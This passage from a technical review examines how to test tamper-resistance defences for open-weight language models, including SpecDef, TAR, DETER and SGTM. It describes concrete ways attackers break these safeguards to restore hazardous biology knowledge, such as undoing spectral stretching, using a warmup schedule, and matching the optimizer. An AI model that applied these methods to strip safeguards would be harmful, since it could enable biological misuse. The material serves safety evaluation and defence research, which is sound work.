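If steep curvature forces an attacker to use low rates, a developer could add steepness on purpose. Rosati and colleagues built a defence on this idea, spectral deformation or SpecDef. It starts from the fact that every weight matrix equals a product $W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, in which $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ stretches. The numbers on the diagonal are the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest of them by a factor $\alpha$ in five randomly chosen layers, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$, and inserts an extra layer that undoes the stretching:

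$$W=\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^{\top}}_{\text{extra layer}}\;\underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^{\top}}_{\text{stretched layer}}.$$

Apart from rounding, the model gives the same answers as before. But Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss that grows in proportion to the largest singular value. In the parabola example, multiplying the steepest curvature by 10,000 would divide the safe learning rate by 10,000, and the flat direction would need about 4.6 million steps instead of 460. In a small test network, the best learning rate for Adam fell from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$.

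With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every attack on the Llama model at the five rates from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ broke the model almost at once, and WMDP-Bio accuracy ended at around 0.2. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, since an attacker wants a usable model. That is reasonable, but too high a learning rate would produce the same pattern. They chose the rates by finding where the undefended model learns, although SpecDef is designed to push the usable rate lower. They argue that at still lower rates the updates become too small to have any numerical effect, so their conclusion depends on this argument as well as on the runs.

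A smaller amount of the same stretching can even help the attacker. With $\alpha$ at 1,000 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, harmful fine-tuning passed the harmfulness target after about 33 steps, compared with 293 for the unmodified model, although at least one of the three runs broke the model. Among the older defences, stretching with $\alpha$ at only 10 cut the steps needed to defeat RepNoise from more than 510 to 26. It also cut the steps for the undefended model from 100 to 20, so RepNoise lost nearly all of its advantage.

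Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the added layer can multiply it back into the neighbouring layer. They also prove that splitting a stretched layer into $k$ layers reduces its largest singular value from $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With $\alpha$ at one million, two additional layers reduced the factor to 100, and the model could learn again. In a small model with every layer stretched, undoing the defence made the model about four times as large for an $\alpha$ of 100,000 and ten times as large for 10 million. They show that, under standard assumptions about neural networks, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so the same countermeasure applies to every defence of this kind. They conclude that slowing convergence can hinder accidental misuse but can't provide security against a capable attacker. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which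 removes much of the reason for releasing the weights.

Evaluators should inspect the weights before training. Stretching by a factor of thousands is easy to see, because none of the other defended models had an average singular value above about 15 in any layer.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) inserts a layer that suppresses or blocks the gradient for examples it recognises as harmful. If the gradient is zero, no learning rate will help, so a loss that stays flat at every rate may point to a blocked gradient, similar to those Athalye and colleagues found in image classifiers. Huang and colleagues claim protection only against an attacker who can't remove or bypass the layer and who has a small budget, with around 100 harmful examples. In an ordinary open-weight release, an attacker can remove the layer.

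### A worked example: DETER

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) searched for the attacker's learning rate more carefully than most studies do. They asked whether a developer can make knowledge harder to acquire by suppressing it during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion weights from scratch.

Glarou and Jaggi used a classifier to rank the pretraining documents by medical content and removed the top 20 per cent of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one step that raised the model's loss on the most medical part of the removed text, equal to 5 per cent of the original total. They trained the comparison model on the filtered text without these extra steps.

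The simulated attacker fine-tuned each model on medical articles from the PubMed database. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to bring the loss on other PubMed articles down to that of a model pretrained on the unfiltered text. If $N$ is that number of tokens, the resistance of a defended model is

$$R=\frac{\min_{\eta}N_{\text{defended}}(\eta)}{\min_{\eta}N_{\text{filtered}}(\eta)}.$$

To find each minimum, Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate separately for every model and every fine-tuning seed, and they also tuned the warmup. They required the best rate to lie inside the range they searched, with the next lower and next higher rates both slower or unable to reach the target. If the best rate had been at the edge, a rate outside the range might have been faster, and the minimum would then have been too high.

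The main models used Muon, a newer alternative to AdamW, in both pretraining and the attack, and the separate searches mostly ended at the same learning rate. But in the models that used AdamW throughout, the best rate was $5\times10^{-4}$ for the filtered models, which served as the reference, and $10^{-3}$ for the suppressed ones. At $5\times10^{-4}$, the next lower rate in the search, the suppressed models took longer to reach the target or never reached it, so tuning on the reference alone would have exaggerated the benefit of suppression.

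| Model size | Filtering only (million tokens) | Filtering and suppression (million tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

At the largest size, RMU needed only 0.15 million tokens when applied to the filtered model after pretraining with the same amount of medical text. Suppression during pretraining was more effective, with little loss of general ability.

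The twentyfold ratio is sensitive to small differences in step count, however. Each attack step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest suppressed model reached the target after about 51 steps and the filtered one after about two and a half. One more step for the filtered model would have lowered the ratio to about 15. The attack also needed little fine-tuning in absolute terms. All the models reached the target within the attack budget, and the largest suppressed model took 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010 per cent of the number used in its pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and don't claim that the trend continues in larger models or with truly hazardous knowledge. They do give good evidence of how much more fine-tuning the suppressed models need than the filtered ones under a properly tuned attack, which is more than most papers on defences offer.

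### Matching the optimizer to the model

Glarou and Jaggi used Muon to attack the models they had pretrained with Muon, because attacks with AdamW were slower. This is an example of optimizer mismatch, where fine-tuning works less well if the optimizer differs from the one used in pretraining.

AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once. Muon keeps a running sum $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ of past gradients and updates the weights with approximately $UV^{\top}$, so that all directions in the matrix receive steps of about equal size. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) reports that the two optimizers produce differently structured weights and that switching between them disrupts what the model has learned. This mismatch matters more now that the developers of large open-weight models such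 as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 pretrain with Muon, because most attack code uses AdamW.

Liu and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Qu and colleagues reproduced it under controlled conditions. They pretrained two models with 561 million weights, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both on encyclopedia text with each optimizer at its best learning rate. The table gives perplexity after fine-tuning divided by perplexity before, so lower is better.

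| Fine-tuning | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon, low-rank | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam, low-rank | 0.733 | 0.721 |

When all the weights were trainable, fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gave better results in both cases. The best learning rate was also lower when the optimizers differed, so a rate that suits a model pretrained with the same optimizer may be too high for one pretrained with another. On Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, full fine-tuning with Adam scored 61.7 per cent on school mathematics and Muon scored 57.4, but the two were equal on common-sense questions.

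These differences are modest, and the evidence for them is mixed. *MuonAll* (2025), which proposes a variant of Muon for fine-tuning, notes that Liu and colleagues found Muon about as good as AdamW for fine-tuning one public model. A mismatch alone is therefore more likely to make an attack look harder than it is than to make a weak safeguard look strong. But when the search over learning rates is also narrow, the choice of optimizer can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. Rosati and colleagues attacked TAR with AdamW, Muon, and two optimizers that estimate the curvature of the loss, AdaHessian and Sophia.

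| Optimizer | Rates tried | WMDP-Bio result for TAR |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$ | Above 0.60 at every rate except the lowest |
| Muon | $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ | About 0.30 at every rate; some runs broke the model at the highest |
| AdaHessian | $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ | At most 0.28; every run broke the model |
| Sophia | $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.62 after about 86 steps at the lowest rate; every run broke the model at the highest |

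TAR would have appeared durable in an evaluation that used only Muon or AdaHessian. The Muon runs were weak even against the undefended model, which had not reached the target after 765 steps at the lowest learning rate and reached it after 190 steps at the highest. Because the highest rate worked best, the search may have stopped too early to find a better, higher rate. With AdaHessian, even the lowest rate was destructive to the TAR model, so the obvious next test was a lower one.

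Evaluators should use the optimizer used in pretraining if the developer has disclosed it, and otherwise try both AdamW and Muon. Each optimizer needs its own range of learning rates. For the filtered 113-million-parameter models in DETER, the best learning rate was $2\times10^{-3}$ with Muon and $5\times10^{-4}$ with AdamW.

### Training all the weights or a few

The right learning rate also depends on whether the evaluator uses full-parameter training or LoRA. LoRA usually starts with one of its two small matrices at zero, so the same rate doesn't produce the same change in the model. Rosati and colleagues used rates between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ for LoRA on a 20-billion-parameter model, roughly 30 to 100 times those in their full-parameter attacks on Llama. An evaluator who switches to LoRA but keeps the full-parameter rate may see no effect and wrongly conclude that the safeguard worked.

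Neither LoRA nor full-parameter fine-tuning is reliably the stronger attack. LoRA broke TAR's biology safeguard where comparable full-parameter runs had failed. But *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that most developers designed their defences for small, constrained updates like LoRA's, and that these defences do poorly when an attacker trains every weight. After an attack with unsafe BeaverTails pairs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, harmful prompts succeeded 56 per cent of the time against ordinary safety training, 73 per cent against the Vaccine defence and 91 per cent against TAR. The paper's own defence, PATCHER, held the figure to 18 per cent, but this rose to 71 per cent when the attack used another dataset. The comparison also depends on how closely the rebuilt versions of the rival defences match the originals.

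LoRA has a further drawback in capability estimates, where the attacker may want to teach the model something new. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2-7B solved 35.6 per cent of a set of programming problems after full-parameter training with Adam, but 27.9 per cent after LoRA training with the same optimizer. LoRA may be enough to remove refusals, but an evaluator who relies on it alone could underestimate what a better-equipped attacker would get from the model. A test should include both methods where the budget allows, with a separate learning-rate search for each.

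## Warmup and the first training steps

An attack run can fail even with a suitable peak learning rate if it reaches that rate too quickly. In the clearest case, Qi and colleagues broke the TAR defence by changing little except the learning rate schedule. Their change to the warmup made an unreliable attack consistently successful, though many papers mention warmup only in a list of settings.

### The re-test of TAR

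TAR trains a model against simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning won't restore hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues attacked the biology model that TAR's developers released. Before any attack, this model scored 28.1 per cent on WMDP-Bio, while the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.1 per cent. The table shows four attacks that trained all the weights on hazardous biology text for 1,000 steps, with AdamW and a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The first three come from the TAR paper, and Qi and colleagues designed the last.

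| Schedule | Batch size | Result in the TAR paper | Result in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 32 | No recovery | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| Constant rate | 64 | About 45% | Above 60% in the best of five runs |
| 30 warmup steps, then constant | 64 | No recovery | Above 60% in the best of five runs, but some runs failed |
| 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | 64 | Not tested | Most of the lost accuracy recovered in every run |

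The last two rows differ only in the schedule. Qi and colleagues estimate that each attack took about $8.8\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, so the better schedule needed no extra computing power. It also helped recover WMDP scores in chemistry and cybersecurity, although the training text was all about biology.

The loss curves suggest why the original attacks were unreliable. With a constant learning rate or 30 warmup steps, the loss shot up during the first few steps. The plot's loss axis extends to 50, while uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11.8. Gradients were also extremely large in these steps, and their axis extends to 2,500. With 100 warmup steps, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

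Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and damaged the model. TAR's apparent strength may therefore have depended on unstable training in the first few steps, which an attacker can avoid with warmup. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues call this instability the key reason that TAR hinders attacks.

The evidence for the weaker statement is good. The new schedule changed both the warmup and the decay, but the decay began only after step 100, so it can't explain why the early spike disappeared. The decay may have contributed to the higher final scores. Qi and colleagues didn't test the proposed mechanism separately, which they could have done by keeping the original schedule and capping the size of the early updates.

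Their result also casts doubt on one piece of evidence in the TAR paper. Tamirisa and colleagues reported a test attack in which the loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, which looked like lasting resistance. A run that badly damages the model at the start and never repairs it could also produce a similar curve.

### How far the first steps can move the weights

With a linear warmup of $W$ steps to a peak rate $\eta$, the learning rate at step $t$ is $\eta t/W$. The first ten rates therefore add up to

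$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\eta\,\frac{t}{W}=\frac{55\,\eta}{W}.$$

Under AdamW, this sum is roughly how far a weight can move. The table shows the formula's results for the schedules in the re-test, assuming the cosine decay ends at zero.

| Schedule | First step | First 10 steps | First 30 steps | All 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $2.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ | 0.020 |
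| 30 warmup steps, then constant | $6.7\times10^{-7}$ | $3.7\times10^{-5}$ | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.020 |
| 100 warmup steps, then cosine decay | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | $9.3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.010 |

In the first ten steps, the constant schedule lets the weights move about 18 times as far as the 100-step warmup does. But over the whole run, the weights could move only half as far in the most reliable attack as in the others. The failed runs therefore had enough training in total, but too much of it came at the start.

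Some programs start the warmup at a rate of zero, so the first update does nothing and the ten-step sums fall to $3.0\times10^{-5}$ and $9.0\times10^{-6}$. In the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues, the first checkpoint falls at a learning rate of zero, so its low harmfulness score is the released model's score and is not evidence that the model resisted training.

The first steps are risky because AdamW normally starts without running averages and so moves almost every weight by the full learning rate at step 1. Such a step can easily overshoot where the loss is very steep, as it appears to be near TAR's weights.

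Low-rank training (LoRA) makes smaller weight changes at the start, which may be one reason it broke TAR at a constant learning rate with no warmup. One of LoRA's two small matrices starts at zero, so the first step changes a typical weight by only a few per cent of the learning rate. This is a rough estimate for a matrix with 4,096 columns, using rank 16 and common starting values. Nobody appears to have tested whether the smaller first step explains why LoRA broke TAR.

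### What a gradient spike does to AdamW

The AdamW formula suggests another way an attack can fail after a bad start. Qi and colleagues did not report or test this mechanism, which is derived below.

Take one weight whose gradient normally has the value $g$, but is $K$ times as large at the first step. Leaving out weight decay and the tiny constant $\epsilon$, AdamW's corrected averages at step $t$ are

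$$\hat m_t=\frac{1+\beta_1^{t-1}\big[(1-\beta_1)K-1\big]}{1-\beta_1^{t}}\,g,\qquad
\hat v_t=\frac{1+\beta_2^{t-1}\big[(1-\beta_2)K^2-1\big]}{1-\beta_2^{t}}\,g^2.$$

The weight moves by the learning rate times $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. At step 1 this ratio is $Kg/(Kg)=1$, so the size of the update equals the learning rate, however big the spike is.

Later updates are much smaller. Suppose that $K$ is 1,000 and that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ have their default values of 0.9 and 0.999. By step 100, $\beta_1^{99}$ is about 0.00003, so the spike has almost vanished from the average in the numerator, and $\hat m_{100}\approx1.003\,g$. But $\beta_2^{99}$ is still about 0.906. This leaves $\sqrt{\hat v_{100}}$ at about $97.5\,g$, and the update is

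$$\frac{1.003}{97.5}\approx 0.010$$

of its normal size. The next table gives the size of the update, as a fraction of the learning rate, for spikes of three sizes. Without a spike, every entry would be 1.

| Step | $K=10$ | $K=100$ | $K=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.041 |

After the largest spike, a weight moves about as far in 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate as it normally would in 30. The model would hardly change over a long run, which an evaluator could easily mistake for resistance to fine-tuning. A spike at step 3 or 5 would have nearly the same effect by step 100.

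Real gradients vary in size and sign, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem. But spikes this large do occur. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, found gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size while pretraining language models with 60 million to one billion weights. They also simulated a spike at step 30 and tracked Adam's averages. The average of the gradient recovered in about 50 steps, but the average of the squared gradient was still inflated more than 200 steps later. Setting the spiked gradients to zero while training a 60-million-weight model improved its final perplexity, which suggests that the spikes harm training.

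The derivation also complicates Qi and colleagues' explanation, because a huge gradient doesn't produce an equally huge update under AdamW. Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, model a single spike and prove that Adam's update stays below

$$(1-\beta_1)\,\sqrt{\frac{\beta_2}{(1-\beta_2)(\beta_2-\beta_1^2)}}$$

times the learning rate if $\beta_2>\beta_1^2$. With the default values, the limit is about 7.3. A jump in the gradients after the averages have settled can still produce an oversized update, which *Adam on Local Time* (2024) puts at $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the intended size. It therefore seems more likely that the damage to TAR began when nearly all the weights took full-sized steps at once, and that the large gradients were partly a result of those steps.

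Gradient clipping solves only part of this problem. It rescales the gradient whenever its overall length $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds a limit $c$:

$$g\;\leftarrow\; g\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\Big).$$

Clipping hardly changes the first update, because its scaling factor appears in both $\hat m_1$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_1}$ and cancels out. But clipping does keep most of the spike out of the averages, which prevents the later stall.

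Warmup shrinks the first update but can't change the first gradient, which is computed from the released weights. If that gradient is already enormous, a run with warmup can still stall unless it also uses gradient clipping. If the gradient instead explodes because of the early updates, warmup can prevent it. The smooth loss under 100 warmup steps suggests that early updates are the cause for TAR. Evaluators should therefore use both warmup and gradient clipping, and report the settings for each.

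When an attack run's loss spikes early and then plateaus, evaluators can check whether the optimizer has stalled by measuring how far the weights move at each step. If the movement is a small fraction of the learning rate, they can reset both of AdamW's averages and continue training. If the loss then starts falling again, that would suggest the optimizer caused the plateau. Huang, Zhu and colleagues' optimizer resets its averages regularly, with 150 steps of warmup after each reset because restarting with empty averages can itself destabilise training.

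### Why warmup stabilises ordinary fine-tuning

Warmup can also determine whether fine-tuning works when the model has no defence. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Better Start*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, on standard language tasks. They used a peak learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and five seeds per experiment. The table gives percentage accuracy on three of the tasks. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question; in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; and in MRPC, whether two sentences mean the same.

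| Schedule with Adam | QNLI | MNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warmup nor decay | 50.54 | 35.45 | 83.71 |
| Decay only | 50.54 | 31.82 | 84.06 |
| Warmup and decay | 90.24 | 84.44 | 85.86 |

Guessing gives about 50 per cent on QNLI and 33 per cent on MNLI, so the model learned almost nothing on these tasks without warmup. In a safety test, an evaluator could have mistaken this failure to learn for a durable safeguard. Adding decay alone didn't help on either task, which makes it more plausible that warmup was also mainly responsible for the result of the TAR re-test. Warmup had only a small effect on MRPC, however, so success on one dataset doesn't show that a schedule will work on another. Chen and colleagues also kept the peak learning rate fixed in this comparison, and the failed runs might have succeeded without warmup at a lower rate.

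They attribute the difference to the shape of the loss around a pretrained model. Pretraining leaves the weights in a broad region, which they call a safety basin, where the model behaves reliably. Large early steps can move the weights out of this region before the optimizer has found a good direction, while warmup keeps them in or near it. TAR may have made the basin much narrower for hazardous text, although neither research team tested this.

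*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes two other explanations from earlier work, that warmup moves the model towards flatter regions and that it controls instability caused by Adam. These can both be true, since a flatter region tolerates larger steps and Adam's steps become more reliable once its running averages settle.

*Adafactor* (2018) compared translation models trained with and without warmup and found that a slowly changing average of squared gradients, with $\beta_2=0.999$, led to stability problems. When a model changes quickly, this average is out of date, and the updates become too small or too large. The paper acknowledges that the instability might have caused the oversized updates instead, but capping the updates made training stable. Capping them in the same way on TAR, with the original constant learning rate, would directly test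 Qi and colleagues' suspicion.

Optimizers meant to make warmup unnecessary do not reliably replace it. RAdam corrects Adam's early steps by formula, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments it scored 49.46 per cent on QNLI, while AdamW with ordinary warmup scored 90.26. On a test of recognising duplicate questions, RAdam scored 63.18 and AdamW 86.51, although RAdam did better on three of the six tasks. Chen and colleagues also caution that the results of ordinary warmup depend on its length, the peak learning rate and the seed, and that it can leave the model in a nearby but mediocre solution.

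### When a long warmup weakens the attack

The DETER study by Glarou and Jaggi is evidence against always choosing a long warmup, a rule the TAR case might suggest. The study measured how many tokens an attacker needs to restore suppressed medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tried warmups of up to 40 steps with AdamW, and of 0, 3 and 10 steps with Muon. The attack reached its target fastest with 3 warmup steps under AdamW and with none under Muon.

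These attacks were very short, which explains part of the difference from TAR. With AdamW, the smallest filtered model reached the target after about 7 steps, and the version with suppression reached it after about 13. With a 40-step warmup, the learning rate would still have been far below its peak at both points.

A rough calculation shows how much this could distort the result. With a 3-step warmup, the learning rates over $n$ steps add up to $(n-1)\eta$, which is $6\eta$ for the filtered model and $12\eta$ for the suppressed one. With a 40-step warmup, the sum is $n(n+1)\eta/80$. If each model needs the same total as before, then

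$$\frac{n(n+1)}{80}\ge 6\;\Rightarrow\; n=22,\qquad \frac{n(n+1)}{80}\ge 12\;\Rightarrow\; n=31.$$

The attack would seem to take 31 steps instead of 13 on the suppressed model, and 22 instead of 7 on the filtered model. An evaluator who reported only the number of steps would make both models look more resistant than they are. The ratio between them would also fall from about 1.9 to 1.4, hiding part of the benefit of suppression. The calculation assumes that only the sum of the learning rates matters, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

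The result with Muon probably has something to do with how the optimizer works. Muon keeps no average of squared gradients for the large weight matrices, so a spike can't shrink their later updates as it can with AdamW. A spike can still distort the direction of the updates through Muon's running sum of gradients. With the momentum setting of 0.95 that Glarou and Jaggi used, an unclipped first gradient 1,000 times the normal size would outweigh all the later ones combined for about 75 steps. However, they clipped their gradients, which would have removed most of this effect.

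Muon may still need warmup. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) studies Muon and related optimizers, assuming that the curvature of the loss depends on how far the loss is from its minimum. In its convergence proof, the learning rate first rises and later falls as that distance shrinks. In pretraining experiments, a schedule based on this result matched or beat the best hand-tuned one in every configuration.

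A model that starts fine-tuning near its target loss may already be past the stage where the learning rate should rise, which could be why Glarou and Jaggi's Muon attacks did best without warmup. If so, a defence that greatly raises the starting loss could make warmup useful again. The best warmup may therefore differ between a defended model and its undefended reference, so evaluators should tune it separately for each.

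### Searching over warmup

Evaluators should search over warmup length and peak learning rate together, because the two interact. Warmup can make an otherwise destructive peak rate usable, and a higher peak can make up for slow progress during a long warmup. A small search could try no warmup, a few steps, and about a tenth of the planned run, each at several peak rates. A tenth of a 1,000-step attack is the 100 steps that worked against TAR, but a tenth of a 30-step attack is only three steps.

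Papers often report warmup as a share of the run, which can hide large differences in the number of steps. The RepNoise attacks used a warmup ratio of 0.1 and batches of four. With 1,000 training examples, the run had 250 steps and the warmup took 25 of them. With 10,000 examples, the warmup took 250 steps, as many as the whole shorter run. These attacks therefore differ in the length of their warmup as well as the amount of data. Reports should give the warmup in steps as well as a percentage, and state the learning rate at the first step.

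Evaluators can record the loss and gradient norm at each of the first 50 or so steps with almost no overhead. If the loss jumps in that period and the attack then fails, they should repeat the attack with a longer warmup and gradient clipping before treating the failure as evidence that the safeguard works. If the loss is smooth but barely falls until the warmup ends, they should try a shorter warmup.

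## How long to train and when to stop

A developer has to finish a safeguard before releasing the weights, but an attacker can then study the released model and decide how long to train it. Zloczower and colleagues argue that a test of fixed length is therefore weak evidence of durability, since an attacker who fails after 500 steps can continue to 5,000.

Suppose an attack needs $t^{*}$ steps to push harmfulness past the chosen threshold, and evaluators stop after $T$ steps without reaching it. They know that $t^{*}>T$ for that configuration, but $t^{*}$ could be $T+1$ or a million. Their result therefore supports a claim of resistance only up to $T$ steps.

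Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some defences train the model to stay safe when its weights or activations change by up to a certain amount. Others train against a simulated attack, which lasts only a single step in Booster and CTRAP. A real attacker can exceed these limits, so Zloczower and colleagues predicted that the protection would weaken as the attacker kept training the model.

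Researchers studying image classifiers ran into the same problem. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) advised evaluators to plot an attack's success against its number of iterations and to check that doubling the iterations doesn't increase success. They saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

### The budgets that earlier tests allowed

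Most published attacks have been short. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful reinforcement learning, gives the usual limits as 250 steps for attacks that train all the weights and 2,000 to 2,500 for LoRA. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the training budgets of ten earlier studies that tried to extract dual-use biology knowledge from language models. The longest attacks on that list came from Łucki and colleagues (2024) and from Deeb and Roger (2024). The table gives the largest values that five of these studies reported in any experiment, followed by those from *Deep Ignorance* itself.

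| Study | Most steps | Largest batch | Most distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 54,258 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 628 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 |

The number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's size. With one example per batch, 3,000 steps process 3,000 examples, while 1,000 steps with batches of 64 process 64,000. Evaluators should therefore also report tokens and distinct examples. The list also understates at least one budget, giving 500 steps for Tamirisa and colleagues, whose paper on the TAR defence reports attacks of 1,000 and 5,000 steps.

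The training budgets worth testing have a natural upper limit. Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers who could train a model from scratch, because they don't need to break anyone's safeguard. The limit is lower for safeguards based on refusals, because an attacker can instead take a public model that has had no safety training and teach it to follow instructions. *Token Buncher* estimates that this takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours, at least 270 times as much compute as its own attacks. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, the longest in the table, took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. That is about a fifteenth of the lower estimate, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and models differ.

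### Cost curves

A cost curve plots the model's harmfulness $h(n)$ and general ability $u(n)$ against the amount of training $n$ the attacker has done. Evaluators plot these curves for both the defended model and the undefended reference, so that readers can apply their own threshold and budget.

Each curve still comes from one attack configuration. The curve that matters for security is

$$h^{*}(n)=\max_{c:\ \mathrm{cost}(c)\le n}s(c),$$

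where $s(c)$ is the harmfulness that configuration $c$ achieves while leaving the model usable. A usable model on a measured curve can at best match $h^{*}$. The curve also leaves out what the attacker spent on collecting data and on failed runs.

The choice of horizontal axis matters too. Zloczower and colleagues plot their results against the number of answer tokens the model trained on, including repeats. Their attacker had seen all 9,000 examples by step 1,125, so the rest of each curve shows the effect of repeating those examples rather than adding new ones.

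### Cost to parity

Evaluators can reduce the curve to one number, as Glarou and Jaggi did in DETER, by measuring how much training brings the defended model level with a model that never had the safeguard. If $L_{\text{def}}(n)$ is the defended model's loss on the restricted subject after $n$ tokens of attack, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss of the undefended model before any attack, the cost to parity is

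$$N_{\text{parity}}=\min\{\,n : L_{\text{def}}(n)\le L_{\text{ref}}\,\}.$$

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) uses this measure to test SGTM, a method meant to confine unwanted knowledge to a part of the weights that the developer can remove. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU reached parity within 50 steps, or 13 million tokens on the restricted subject. The SGTM model took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, the same as a model pretrained on strictly filtered data.

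A model may need more fine-tuning to reach parity simply because it is weaker and learns more slowly. SGTM had also made the model somewhat worse at general knowledge, so *Beyond Data Filtering* tested this explanation by attacking filtered models whose pretraining had stopped early, at the same level of general ability as the SGTM model. In the later stages of the attack, the SGTM model's loss matched that of a model pretrained with a weaker filter, so part of its apparent advantage may reflect general weakness.

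Matching a model on one measure doesn't guarantee matching it on another. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the largest suppressed model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, but after eight times as much training it was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Evaluators who care about question answering would have to base the target on that.

The measurement interval also limits precision. If evaluators score the model every ten steps, they will record an attack that reaches parity at step 2 and one that reaches it at step 10 as both needing 10 steps.

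### The tamper resistance integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a framework for attacking open-weight models, summarise the whole run by an area. They define safety as one minus the accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability as the mean accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the average of their product over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\frac1T\int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot\mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

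(The formula in the paper lacks the factor $1/T$, but the paper's scores lie between 0 and 1, which implies an average.) Dahlgren and Muhamed attack each model for 500 steps and measure it every 100. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. A score taken only at the end would miss this difference.

However, the area can rank a removable safeguard above one that holds. Suppose that two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout. Model A has a safety of 0.75 for 400 steps, the level of guessing, and then drops to 0.30. Model B stays at 0.62. Over 500 steps, A scores

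$$\frac{400\,(0.75\times0.6)+100\,(0.30\times0.6)}{500}=0.396,$$

while B scores $0.62\times0.6=0.372$. A ranks higher, although an attacker ends up with 70 per cent accuracy from A and only 38 per cent from B. If the attack runs for 1,000 steps and nothing else changes, A falls to 0.288 and the ranking reverses.

A model can also score well on the integral because it never learned much biology, so the ranking doesn't isolate what a safeguard adds. Two small models without any special defence, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, ranked first and second of eleven, with scores of 0.358 and 0.334. The best defended model, a version of Llama 3 8B, scored 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B. That gap of 0.005 is too small to interpret, because halving the batch size changed the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022. The two models also come from different Llama releases, so they may differ in more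 than the defence.

TAR came last with a score of 0.145, with an average safety of 0.917 and an average capability of 0.144. That safety figure means the model answered about 8 per cent of questions correctly, where guessing would get 25 per cent, so it probably often failed to give a readable answer. The integral correctly penalises this, but readers need to see the safety and capability curves separately to understand why the score is low.

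A report should present the cost curve first of the three measures, because readers can calculate the other two from it but can't reconstruct it from them.

### What longer training did to six defences

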